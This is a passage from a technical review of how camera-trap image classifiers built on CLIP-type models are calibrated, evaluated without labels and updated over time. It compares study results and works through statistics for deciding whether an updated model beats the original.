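Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures. On 60 of them its average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its answers are right. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60% and 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

Over all 100 pictures, the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 74%. An operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would therefore be 7 points too optimistic. This error cannot exceed the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall average. Average confidence would be a good estimate of accuracy on the new pictures if the ECE on them were low, but computing the ECE requires labels.

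The standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax, just as $\tau$ does in the formula for the confidence score. The operator chooses $T$ using labelled pictures that the model didn't train on. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. For the earlier picture with logits of 6 for impala, 5 for zebra and 4 for leopard, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to about 51%, 31% and 19%.

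The answer is still "impala", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. So temperature scaling, unlike logit correction, doesn't change the predicted labels or the accuracy. It can make a confidence score easier to interpret, but it can't repair a bad update.

#### Does calibration carry over to new conditions?

Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained five networks on about 369,000 cropped camera-trap pictures, mostly from France, and tested them in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. For the more accurate networks, nearly the same temperature worked best in all three places. A shared temperature lowered the calibration error by 38% on average, but they chose it using labels from those places, so a fourth site might benefit less.

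The smallest network was the least accurate and the worst calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34% in Portugal. This is a problem for operators because a classifier's confidence can be least reliable when the classifier most needs replacing.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, including recognising animals at new camera locations. Models that started from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated under changed conditions than models trained from scratch. For a single model, the most robust method was to fit the temperature, or a similar correction, on held-out pictures plus about a tenth as many images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. The unrelated images presumably raise the fitted temperature, which helps when new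 conditions make the model overconfident.

The same method often worsened calibration on pictures like the training data. An operator would therefore have to know whether conditions have changed before choosing which temperature to use, but the confidence score was supposed to help show whether they had. The camera-trap test also compares different places rather than different months at one place.

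#### What adaptation does to confidence

Adapting a model can make its confidence less reliable even when its accuracy improves. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (August 2026), Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text input for each new picture without using labels. On four variants of ImageNet, TPT raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8%, but it also raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0 to 12.1.

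Much of this increase occurred without any change in the model's answers. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, TPT left the predicted label unchanged for 83% of the pictures. Accuracy on those pictures therefore stayed the same, but the model became more confident in both its right and wrong answers, raising average confidence by 12.9 points and the ECE by 10.5.

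For each picture, their remedy compares the entropy of the original and adapted models' probabilities. Entropy is low when most of the probability goes to one class. If the adapted model's entropy is lower, the program raises that model's temperature until its entropy matches the original's. This reduces the average ECE for TPT to 5.6 without changing any predicted label. The remedy can make calibration worse when the original model is underconfident. For another adaptation method, on the object collection Caltech101, it raised the ECE from 1.7 to 5.4.

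The problem also occurs in methods that use labels. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train small additions to CLIP on a few labelled pictures. The paper attributes it to a wider gap between the largest and smallest logit, because training with cross-entropy keeps raising confidence after the answer is already right. Rescaling the logits to the original model's range helps only a little. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of TPT from 12.1 to 10.0.

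Comparing confidence is therefore a poor way to choose between the original and the updated model, because the updated one will often be more confident whether or not it is more accurate. These results come from CLIP, and the calibration of BioCLIP 2 after fine-tuning on images from a fixed camera could differ.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator can also estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures by setting a confidence threshold on labelled ones. Suppose a classifier was right on 80% of last month's labelled pictures. The operator picks the threshold that 80% of all those pictures exceed, say 0.7. If only 65% of this month's pictures exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy for this month is 65%. The method still works if the classifier is overconfident, as long as it is overconfident in the same way in both months. It fails if tall grass causes more errors without lowering the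 classifier's confidence. At a new site, the operator would have to set the threshold using labelled pictures from other cameras.

If only the mix of species changes, the operator can calculate ordinary accuracy by multiplying each species' known accuracy by its new share of the pictures and adding up the results. But the shares usually come from the classifier's own answers, which may be wrong for the reasons already described.

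WildFiT makes its own labelled test set. Rastikerdar and Guan keep 10% of the cut-out animals of each species out of training and paste them onto recent pictures of the empty scene. The species of each pasted animal is already known, so WildFiT can measure accuracy against the current grass and light before any real animal walks past. To save energy, it makes new test pictures only for new backgrounds and reuses earlier results for the rest.

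This approach measures the effect of the background much better than the effect of the animals. The cut-outs come from older pictures, so the test can't show that a species has grown a winter coat or that infrared light makes it look different. It also can't cover species for which the program has no cut-outs.

A labelled random sample also avoids the assumptions here. With 100 independent pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, about the same as the typical error of the confidence-based prediction under the optimistic correlation of 0.907. Such a sample could distinguish a camera where accuracy is 60% from one where it is 90%. It would give a much less precise estimate of balanced accuracy, because 100 random pictures might include only two leopards.

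### Can the operator stop updating?

After a year of updates, a model may have learned most of what it can from a site's images. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight cameras with records longer than a year. They trained the models with the improved recipe, stopped updating them at a certain point, and used the resulting models on all later intervals.

| Share of intervals used for training (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
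|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2 |
| 25 | 73.1 |
| 50 | 77.8 |
| 75 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 84.9 |

Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy generally improves with more updates. That is plausible, but each row comes from a different test. The model with no training is tested on the whole record, the next one on only the last three quarters, and the one after that on only the second half. The last row can't follow this pattern, because no intervals remain to test on. It presumably comes from some other test, such as the usual one in which the model is updated after every interval.

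The figures could rise without any learning if later intervals are easier. Suppose the zero-shot classifier scores 70% in the first half of a record and 85% in the second, for an overall average of 77.5%. If updates stopped halfway, an updated model that had learned nothing would score 85%, because it would be tested only on the second half. Testing the zero-shot classifier on the same remaining intervals as each updated model would show whether easier intervals explain the rise, and it needs no new training.

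The drop from 76.2% to 73.1% suggests that the early updates did harm, even with the improved recipe. Different test intervals could also explain the drop. But if the first quarter of updates had changed nothing, the zero-shot classifier would have to score about 85.5% in the first quarter of the record and 73.1% afterwards, assuming equally long quarters. A 12-point gap across eight cameras is possible, but it is more likely that a few months of pictures cover too few species and conditions.

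An operator could therefore start labelling at once but wait before deploying an updated model. The wait will depend on the site. At these cameras, a quarter of the record covered at least three months and half covered at least six, but eight cameras are too few to support a general rule.

Stopping updates too early can also hurt performance. At one Serengeti camera, Rastikerdar and Guan compared WildFiT with a version that trained only once. The two performed alike until WildFiT's first retraining, after which the version without updates performed much worse. This all happened within 37 days, though WildFiT's classifier probably depends more on the background than BioCLIP 2 does.

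### Update now or skip?

Labelling a month of pictures costs time, so an operator would like to know in advance whether it will pay off. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a choice at every interval. When interval $j$ ends, the operator has the model $\theta_{j-1}$, the labelled pictures from earlier intervals, and the unlabelled pictures from interval $j$. To adapt means to label the new pictures and train $\theta_j$ on everything so far. To skip means to keep using $\theta_{j-1}$. In hindsight, adapting was the right choice if

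$$\text{BA}(\theta_j,\, T_{j+1}) > \text{BA}(\theta_{j-1},\, T_{j+1})$$

and skipping was right otherwise. The operator has to choose before seeing any pictures from interval $j+1$.

The paper uses 80 cameras to test two rules for deciding when to adapt the classifier. Under the confidence rule, the operator adapts when the average maximum softmax probability on the new pictures falls below a threshold. (The paper says this score comes from $\theta_j$, which doesn't exist until the operator has adapted, so $\theta_{j-1}$ is presumably intended.) Under the feature-distance rule, the operator averages the CLIP features of each species' labelled pictures, measures how far each new picture is from the nearest average, and adapts when the typical distance exceeds a threshold. Both thresholds depend on how zero-shot BioCLIP 2 behaves on the same new pictures.

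The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. The overall figures for always skipping and always adapting are plain averages of the other two columns.

| Policy | Cases where skipping is right | Cases where adapting is right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always skip | 86.2 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Always adapt | 65.3 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| Random choice | – | – | 77.4 |
| Confidence rule | – | – | 75.9 |
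| Feature-distance rule | – | – | 76.4 |
| Perfect choice | 86.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

The two rules made the right choice in only 47% to 48% of cases, so an operator could do as well by tossing a coin, though the rules don't appear to be worse than that. Random choice should average 76.4%, midway between the scores for always skipping and always adapting, so the random run in the table scored about a point above average by chance.

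Such rules might fail because they measure whether the new pictures are unusual, while the right choice depends on whether training on them will help next month. A month of thick fog would produce low confidence and large distances, so both rules would tend to trigger an update. But if the fog clears, the new labels may be of little use.

#### How balancing the cases affects the result

Jeon and colleagues selected the cases so that updating was the right choice in exactly half of them. This makes the test fair, because a rule that always gives the same answer can't score well. With a real camera, updating may be right more or less often than that, and the best default depends on how often it helps.

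If the average accuracies in the table still apply, always updating would be better than never updating when updates help in more than about 46% of intervals. If they helped in 80% of intervals, always updating would score about 84.7% and never updating 68.9%. Choosing correctly every time would score 88.9%, only about 4 points more than always updating. If updates helped in 30% of intervals, never updating would score 79.7% and always updating 72.6%. A site's own record of successful and failed updates could therefore be more useful than either of the tested rules.

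The cameras aren't a random sample either, because they, like the 50 cameras in the post-processing test, come from the 474 where local training can help. Skipping an update also differs from never updating, because the model the operator keeps may already have been updated many times. The test doesn't include the option of going back to the zero-shot classifier.

As with model selection, luck probably accounts for some of the perfect choice's 11-point lead over the tested rules. The two models differ by 21 to 25 points on average, although their training data differs by only one interval. No rule could predict the part of that difference due to luck.

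### Retraining when the scene changes

WildFiT decides when to retrain in two stages, first testing for a change and then checking whether the change matters. For backgrounds, it uses a statistical test to compare the pixel values of each new picture of the empty scene with those of an earlier one. The earlier picture must have been taken within an hour of the same time of day, so that nightfall isn't counted as a change of season. For species, it waits for 100 new predictions and tests whether the mix of predicted species differs from the mix at the last retraining.

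Both tests raise an alarm when a difference at least as large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A thousand such tests would therefore produce about fifty false alarms even if nothing had changed. To avoid retraining after every alarm, WildFiT first estimates its current accuracy. If the background has changed, it uses images of animals pasted onto the new background. If the mix of species has changed, it uses its known accuracy on each species. It retrains only if the estimate has fallen by more than a set amount since the last retraining. At the camera followed for 37 days, the program ran this check nearly a thousand times and retrained seven times.

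Rastikerdar and Guan compared the trigger with fixed schedules at 27 Serengeti locations. When only backgrounds changed, the fixed schedules called for retraining every 2 to 21 days. With the same number of retrainings, the trigger was up to 1.5 points more accurate than a schedule using the same selection of backgrounds, and it needed at least four fewer retrainings to reach a given accuracy. When only the species mix changed, checking for an expected loss was up to 1 point better than retraining at every alarm.

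These gains are small, so a fixed schedule is reasonable when retraining takes few resources. The trigger is most useful on battery-powered devices, because a check can use as little as 1/200 of the energy of retraining.

WildFiT succeeds where the two StreamTrap rules fail because it solves an easier problem. It makes its own labelled training pictures for the current scene, so it doesn't have to guess whether a person's labels will be worth the effort. It also measures accuracy on test pictures, while the other rules rely on confidence or distance. Like them, it can't predict what will happen next month. It tests the retrained model only to set a new reference for later checks, not to decide whether to keep the old model.

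For operators who label by hand, labelling usually costs more than training. Suppose a camera takes 400 pictures a month and an update raises ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points, which saves 20 corrections a month. If a label and a correction take equal work, an operator who labels 400 pictures just for the update needs 20 months to recover that work. If staff check every picture anyway, the labels require no extra work and the operator can train a new model every month. The operator then only has to decide which model to use.

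### Comparing the two models side by side

An operator with monthly labels can make that decision by testing the models on the newest pictures before training on them:

1. Keep the original classifier in service, and save the model trained on all intervals up to $j-1$.
2. When interval $j$ has labels, let both models classify its pictures. Neither has trained on them, so this is a real test on later data.
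3. For each species, count the pictures that only the updated model gets right and those that only the original gets right.
4. Switch to the updated model if its balanced accuracy is higher by more than the sampling error and no important species has clearly got worse. Otherwise, stay with the original.
5. Add interval $j$ to the training data, train the next model, and repeat the test a month later.

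#### How large is the sampling error?

Suppose interval $j$ has 20 independent leopard pictures and a model's true accuracy on leopards is 80%. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.089$$

or about 9 points. Results anywhere from 62% to 98% would be unsurprising.

When two models classify the same pictures, only those on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Let $b$ be the number that only the updated model gets right, $c$ the number that only the original gets right, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

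$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Say the original gets 14 of the 20 leopards right and the updated model gets 17, with four that only the updated model gets right ($b = 4$) and one that only the original gets right ($c = 1$). The updated model is ahead by 15 percentage points, but the standard error is 10.7 points. If the two models were equally good, five pictures would split at least as unevenly as four to one, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. So this result isn't a reason to switch. To bring that probability below 5%, the split would have to be at least six to none, a difference of 30 points.

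Bursts make the standard error larger. If the 20 pictures come from four bursts of five frames, it is closer to 20 points than to 9 for a single model. The sequences in Dussert and colleagues' test sites range from 1 to 213 images. Counting each burst as one observation is safer, with one prediction made by averaging the logits of its frames. In their tests, this averaging gave much better accuracy than single images and the best calibration of the four methods they tried.

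Balanced accuracy is easier to compare than accuracy on a single species. With eight species like the leopards above, the standard error of the difference in balanced accuracy is 10.7 divided by the square root of 8, or about 3.8 points. A lead of about 7.5 points, twice the standard error, would be fairly convincing. The improved recipe's average gain of 6.4 points would be hard to distinguish from noise in one interval, but it could become clear after two or three if the operator combines the results.

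If an operator checks eight species and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. A clear drop for one species is therefore a reason to look at its pictures and watch it next month, unless the species is important enough that the operator would rather be too cautious.

#### What to do when the result is unclear

Small cameras will often give no clear winner. Staying with the original is a sensible default where it is already accurate, since the improved recipe gained almost nothing on average at the half of the 20 main cameras where the original did best. Gains tend to be larger where the original is weak, so they should show up sooner. With this default, however, an operator might take many months to adopt an updated model that is truly 4 points better.

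The procedure also has a delay. By the time $\theta_{j-1}$ has passed its test, the operator can train $\theta_j$ on more data, but $\theta_j$ hasn't been tested on later pictures. Using $\theta_{j-1}$ is the cautious choice. If the updated models have won several rounds in a row, the newest is probably worth using, though the large differences between successive models in the adapt-or-skip test are a reason for care. The operator can compare $\theta_j$ with $\theta_{j-1}$ in the same way once the next labels arrive.

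Running both models also reduces the labelling needed to compare them. When they give the same answer for a picture, they are both right or both wrong, so that picture doesn't affect the difference in their number of correct answers. If they disagree on 40 of 400 pictures, labelling those 40 shows which model gets more pictures right overall. To compare balanced accuracy, the operator also needs the number of pictures of each species, which labelling a random sample of the other 360 can help estimate.

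The disagreements are useful for species that the test can't cover. If no leopard appeared in interval $j$, the comparison can't show whether the update has made the model worse at leopards. But if a leopard turns up next month and the original model labels it "leopard" while the updated model labels it "impala", the picture will go to a person because the models disagree.

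## Do the findings hold under other assumptions and in other fields?

StreamTrap's main results assume that the operator knows which species to expect, and they exclude any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval. Jeon and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time at ten randomly chosen cameras. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. Both trained models use the improved recipe, Balanced Softmax plus LoRA.

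| Model | Main setting | 1,096 candidate species | Rare species in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 82.5 | 37.8 | 73.1 |
| Accumulated model | 83.7 | 76.7 | 73.4 |
| Oracle model | 88.3 | 86.1 | 66.8 |

### When nobody knows which species to expect

In the first test, the models had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark instead of the few that occur at each camera. The zero-shot classifier lost 44.7 points, while the accumulated model lost only 7.0. With the full list, a model has to distinguish an impala from every other antelope in 17 collections, rather than only from a zebra or a gazelle, for example.

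Local labels show which species live at the site, and the zero-shot classifier has no access to that information. A trained model's bias against species without training images usually does harm. Here it mostly helps, because nearly all of the thousand or so extra species really never walk past the camera. (Balanced Softmax doesn't push those species' logits down directly. The training probably gets the same result by moving the pictures' features towards the class vectors of the local species, but nobody has checked.)

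Some of the zero-shot errors may reflect inconsistent labelling more than failure to recognise the animals. Vyskočil and Picek note that camera-trap collections label animals at different levels, such as species, genus or family. If the pooled label list contains both "bird" and particular kinds of bird, the zero-shot classifier can recognise the animal and still pick the wrong label. A model trained on local labels learns which name the site uses.

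The accumulated model's lead of 38.9 points therefore overstates what training adds. Someone who knows the local fauna can write a species list in an afternoon. With that list, the zero-shot classifier returns to 82.5% and the lead falls to 1.2 points. An operator without such help could limit the zero-shot classifier to the species labeled so far, which would require no training but would miss every new species. The test didn't include this option, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from training and how much from the list.

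An operator who can't list the species may also want a warning when an unlisted one appears. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this on iWildCam with methods based on CLIP. Training on a few labelled images per class clearly improved accuracy on the listed classes, but the zero-shot methods were better at detecting images of unlisted ones. An updated model might label more images correctly but also be more likely to mistake an unlisted species for a listed one.

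### When rare species count

In the second test, the scarce species appeared only in the test set, because they had too few pictures to split between training and testing. All three models did worse, but the oracle model lost 21.5 points and ended up 6.3 points below the zero-shot classifier.

The oracle must be very poor at the rare species to lose this much. If a third of the species in an average test are rare and accuracy on the others is unchanged, the zero-shot classifier recognises about 54% of the rare species' pictures, the accumulated model 53% and the oracle 24%.

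Jeon and colleagues suspect that the oracle adapts too closely to the common species, while the accumulated model keeps more of its general knowledge because it adapts step by step. The second half of this explanation is doubtful because each accumulated model starts again from BioCLIP 2, and by the last rounds its training data are almost the same as the oracle's. If too much training on common species is the cause, the accumulated model should also get worse at rare species as the archive grows. An operator could see no harm from the first few updates and find two years later that the model misses leopards. An average over all rounds would hide this decline, so checking for it requires scores for each round.

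With only ten cameras, only the largest of these differences is clearly more than chance. Across the 20 cameras in the main comparison, the recipe's gain over the zero-shot classifier had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If it varies as much here, an average over ten cameras has a standard error of about 3 points. The 38.9-point lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the leads of 1.2 and 0.3 points could easily be. The oracle's deficit of 6.3 points is about twice the standard error, so it could be real or could come from two or three unusual cameras. Jeon and colleagues also didn't report results for naive updating under either condition.

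### Medical images

To check the main finding in another field, researchers would need to take a pre-trained model, train a copy of it on earlier images from the place where it will be used, and test both the original and the copy on later images. No published study of medical images seems to have done all of this, though several cover part of the problem.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, 2023) examines what happens when a disease is more or less common in use than it was during development. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the images that show a disease and 10% of those that don't. If half of all patients have the disease, 90% of the flagged images are correct. If only 5% have it, 32% are correct. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases, because a pure label shift doesn't change it. Godau found that such shifts can worsen a classifier's calibration,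 make its decision threshold unsuitable and make its validation scores less useful, and proposed correcting for them with an estimate of the new prevalence. These findings concern trained classifiers that are left unchanged, so they don't show whether retraining on past patients would be better or worse than using a zero-shot model.

The closest medical parallel to StreamTrap's class bias comes from ultrasound. *Adapting Vision-Language Foundation Model for Next Generation Medical Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP-type models on data with many cases of disease, then used them to classify images as benign or malignant from the class names alone. Accuracy generally fell because the models now favoured "malignant". But the AUC, the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one, often held steady or improved. For CLIP, it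 rose by 5.4% and 6.7% on two of the collections.

Adding a constant to the "malignant" logit changes the predicted labels but not the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same. The ultrasound result therefore fits the explanation Mai and colleagues gave for absent classes, in which training biases the logits but leaves the features usable. However, most of these models were close to guessing before fine-tuning, so they had little accuracy to lose.

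If the logits are the problem, a few labels might be enough to correct them. *TCLA* (2026) uses a small set of labelled images to adjust each class's logits without changing the model's parameters. It improved on the zero-shot results across nine medical image collections. A hospital could try this before any fine-tuning, though the correction may not suit later patients if they differ from those it was fitted to.

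### Satellite images

The closest result to the full comparison comes from satellite images, where fine-tuning improved accuracy. Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of satellite images in 62 categories of land use, such as airports. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on FMoW's shifted test set, measured on the group of images a model classifies least accurately. CLIP scored 18.7% without fine-tuning and 40.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

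According to *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), the shifted test images were taken later than the training images. But *StarFT* (2025), from which Morelli and colleagues took the fine-tuned result, notes that the test images also come from different places, so the gain can't be attributed to time alone. The model also trained only once, so the result doesn't show the effect of repeated updates at one site.

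Wild-Time, a 2022 group of datasets, arranges some of the same images by date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes Wild-Time's satellite images as changing in time and place together, and its yearbook portraits as changing gradually. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) used both datasets to test whether older models can help classify future images. They tried averaging the parameters of successive models, shrinking the newest model's parameters towards zero, and extending the trend in parameters from one model to the next. No method was consistently better than using the newest model unchanged.

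This is a useful warning about the gains from post-processing at wildlife cameras, because Madaan and colleagues, unlike Jeon and colleagues, chose their settings from past data only. At each step, they took the setting that would have worked best on the data just received and applied it to the next period. But they averaged trained models with each other, not with a pre-trained image-text model, and their comparison has no zero-shot classifier, so it can't show whether any of the updates was worth making.

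Most recent studies on adapting CLIP to satellite images are not designed to answer this question. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), for instance, compares zero-shot CLIP with seven other existing methods, using one fixed split of each dataset and the same number of training images for every class. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it removes class imbalance from the training data, and the split doesn't separate earlier years from later ones.

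### Web images

An image-text model can also perform worse on newer data if nobody updates it. For *TiC-CLIP* (2023), Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues collected 12.7 billion dated image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. On a retrieval task built from 2021 and 2022 data, OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data end in 2020, scored about 8% lower than more recently trained models. They kept a model up to date by continuing its training and mixing in old data, which took 2.5 times less computation than training from scratch.

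These updates add billions of varied images with free text, while a wildlife camera adds a few hundred pictures, mostly of two species. The classes also change differently over time. A leopard looks the same as it did in 2020 and has the same name, whereas a phone released in 2022 doesn't appear in the older model's training data. Product photographs would probably behave more like the web data, but this is a guess.

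Varied training data don't prevent forgetting either. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), plain fine-tuning of CLIP on a general collection of captioned images lowered its average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. The paper's method, which adds components to preserve the model's original knowledge, kept the drop below 1%.

An older result supports not updating the model. In *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner*, Thengane, Khan and colleagues (2022) found that frozen CLIP beat the best continual-learning methods in most settings on five standard benchmarks. Despite the title, CLIP learned nothing during the tests. The comparison favours CLIP, because continual-learning methods usually can't reuse old data. Jeon and colleagues also note that most continual-learning benchmarks divide their data artificially, without real dates. None of these web studies trains a classifier on one site's past images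 and tests it on that site's later ones.

### Where fine-tuning clearly wins

The strongest counterexample also comes from wildlife cameras. WILDS, a group of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, includes a version of iWildCam with 182 categories. Morelli and colleagues list results for the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fine-tuned separately on iWildCam and ImageNet. The iWildCam row gives macro F1, and the other rows give accuracy in percent.

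| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 11.0 | 35.6 | +24.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 61.9 | 71.7 | +9.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.1 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 50.0 | 44.5 | −5.5 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 77.7 | 71.3 | −6.4 |

Fine-tuning more than triples the iWildCam score. The test images come from different cameras, not later months, so this doesn't test change over time. But it shows that ordinary fine-tuning can help a great deal with wildlife images under changed conditions, so we need to find out what is different in StreamTrap.

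The choice of measure doesn't explain it, because macro F1 gives each species equal weight. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it because iWildCam is imbalanced. (FMoW does use ordinary accuracy within each group, so the measure could matter more there.)

The number of labels alone doesn't explain whether fine-tuning helps. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images made it worse at drawings and hard photographs. On iWildCam, even a few labelled images per class improved accuracy.

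The starting model is the most likely explanation. CLIP scores 11.0 on iWildCam's new cameras, so an update has little accuracy to destroy. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports 14.9% zero-shot accuracy on iWildCam. CLIP is also weak on satellite images, which *TimeSenCLIP* (2025) attributes to the difference between ordinary photographs and images with several spectral bands. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) finds more generally that data unlike CLIP's training data give lower zero-shot accuracy and leave more room for tuning. It estimates the room for improvement from how far apart the classes lie in the frozen model's features. An operator with a few labels could compute this before training, though nobody has tried it on StreamTrap.

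Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain whether fine-tuning helps. In the ImageNet rows, CLIP starts with higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet-A, yet fine-tuning raises its accuracy on the first and lowers it on the second. ImageNet-V2 was built to resemble ImageNet, so what the model learns in fine-tuning carries over.

iWildCam also pools pictures from many cameras, so the model sees the same species against many backgrounds. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned at single iWildCam locations, overall accuracy didn't improve. But their starting model had already trained on 53 other locations, so pooling and the quality of the starting model changed together, and we can't separate their effects. Pooling seems to help less when the species differ. *WildIng* (2026) evaluated models trained on collections such as Snapshot Serengeti on cameras in the American south-west, and only one of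 them had a higher macro F1 than the model it was built from.

Cropping reduces the dependence on background too. Vyskočil and Picek trained a network on full pictures and got 85.9% at familiar locations but 53.0% at new ones. With cropped animals, the figures were 90.1% and 75.0%. StreamTrap uses cropped pictures, so when the scene changes, an operator who trains on full frames could see larger losses than StreamTrap reports.

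Restraining the update is also more worthwhile when the starting model is good. Morelli and colleagues added a penalty for moving the image vectors away from the original ones. With this penalty, a model trained on ImageNet averaged 64.5% accuracy on the four shifted collections, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP. On iWildCam's new cameras, the penalty made no clear difference (34.7 with it, 35.6 without). Averaging the original and fine-tuned parameters equally gave only 30.8, although Wortsman and colleagues had found that this helped on iWildCam. The results come from different training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

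### Conditions that change the risk

The table lists conditions that make an update more or less likely to do harm. Most rows rest on a single study, and several conditions can apply at the same site, so an operator can't determine whether an update will do harm by adding up the rows.

| Condition | Risk of harm | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model is already accurate at the site | Higher | Naive updating cost about 31 points at the ten better cameras and 15 at the ten weaker ones | Jeon and colleagues |
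| The original model is very weak on this kind of image | Lower | Fine-tuning raised CLIP's macro F1 at new iWildCam cameras from 11.0 to 35.6 | Morelli and colleagues |
| Nobody can list the local species | Lower | With 1,096 candidates, the updated model scored 76.7% and the zero-shot classifier 37.8% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Rare species count towards the score | Higher | The oracle model scored 66.8% and the zero-shot classifier 73.1% | Jeon and colleagues |
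| Some species have no training images | Higher | Accuracy on those species fell from 26.4% to 1.9% | Tu and colleagues |
| The training data lean towards one class | Higher | Ultrasound models shifted towards "malignant" and lost accuracy | *Adapting Vision-Language Foundation Model for Next Generation Medical Ultrasound Image Analysis* |
| New images look unlike the training images | Higher | Accuracy fell by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R but rose by 9.8 on ImageNet-V2 | Morelli and colleagues |
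| The training pictures show the whole scene | Higher | Accuracy was 33 points lower at new locations with full pictures, and 15 points lower with cropped ones | Vyskočil and Picek |
| The model must also detect unlisted species | Higher | Training on a few labels improved accuracy but made detection worse | *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* |
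| Training corrects for class counts and changes few parameters | Lower | Accuracy over time was 82.2%, compared with 53.2% for naive updating | Jeon and colleagues |
| The images have changed since pre-training, and the update uses broad, recent data | Lower | CLIP scored about 8% below newer models on data from 2021 and 2022 | Garg and colleagues |
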